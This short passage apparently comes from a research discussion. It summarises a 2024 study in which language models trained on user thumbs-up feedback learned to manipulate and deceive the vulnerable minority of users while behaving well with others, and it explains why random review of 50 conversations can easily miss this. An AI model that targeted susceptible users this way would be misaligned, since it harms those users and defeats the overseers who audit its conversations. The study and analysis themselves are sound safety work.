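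Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

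Scoring replies one at a time would not remove the incentive to manipulate users who seem easily swayed. A thumbs-up can reward the same reply that manipulated the user. A contextual bandit also learns to act differently in different contexts, and the context includes any message that suggests its writer is easily swayed. A long horizon could make the problem worse by rewarding a model for gradually winning a user's trust.

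Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and a reviewer reads 50 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them involves a vulnerable user.
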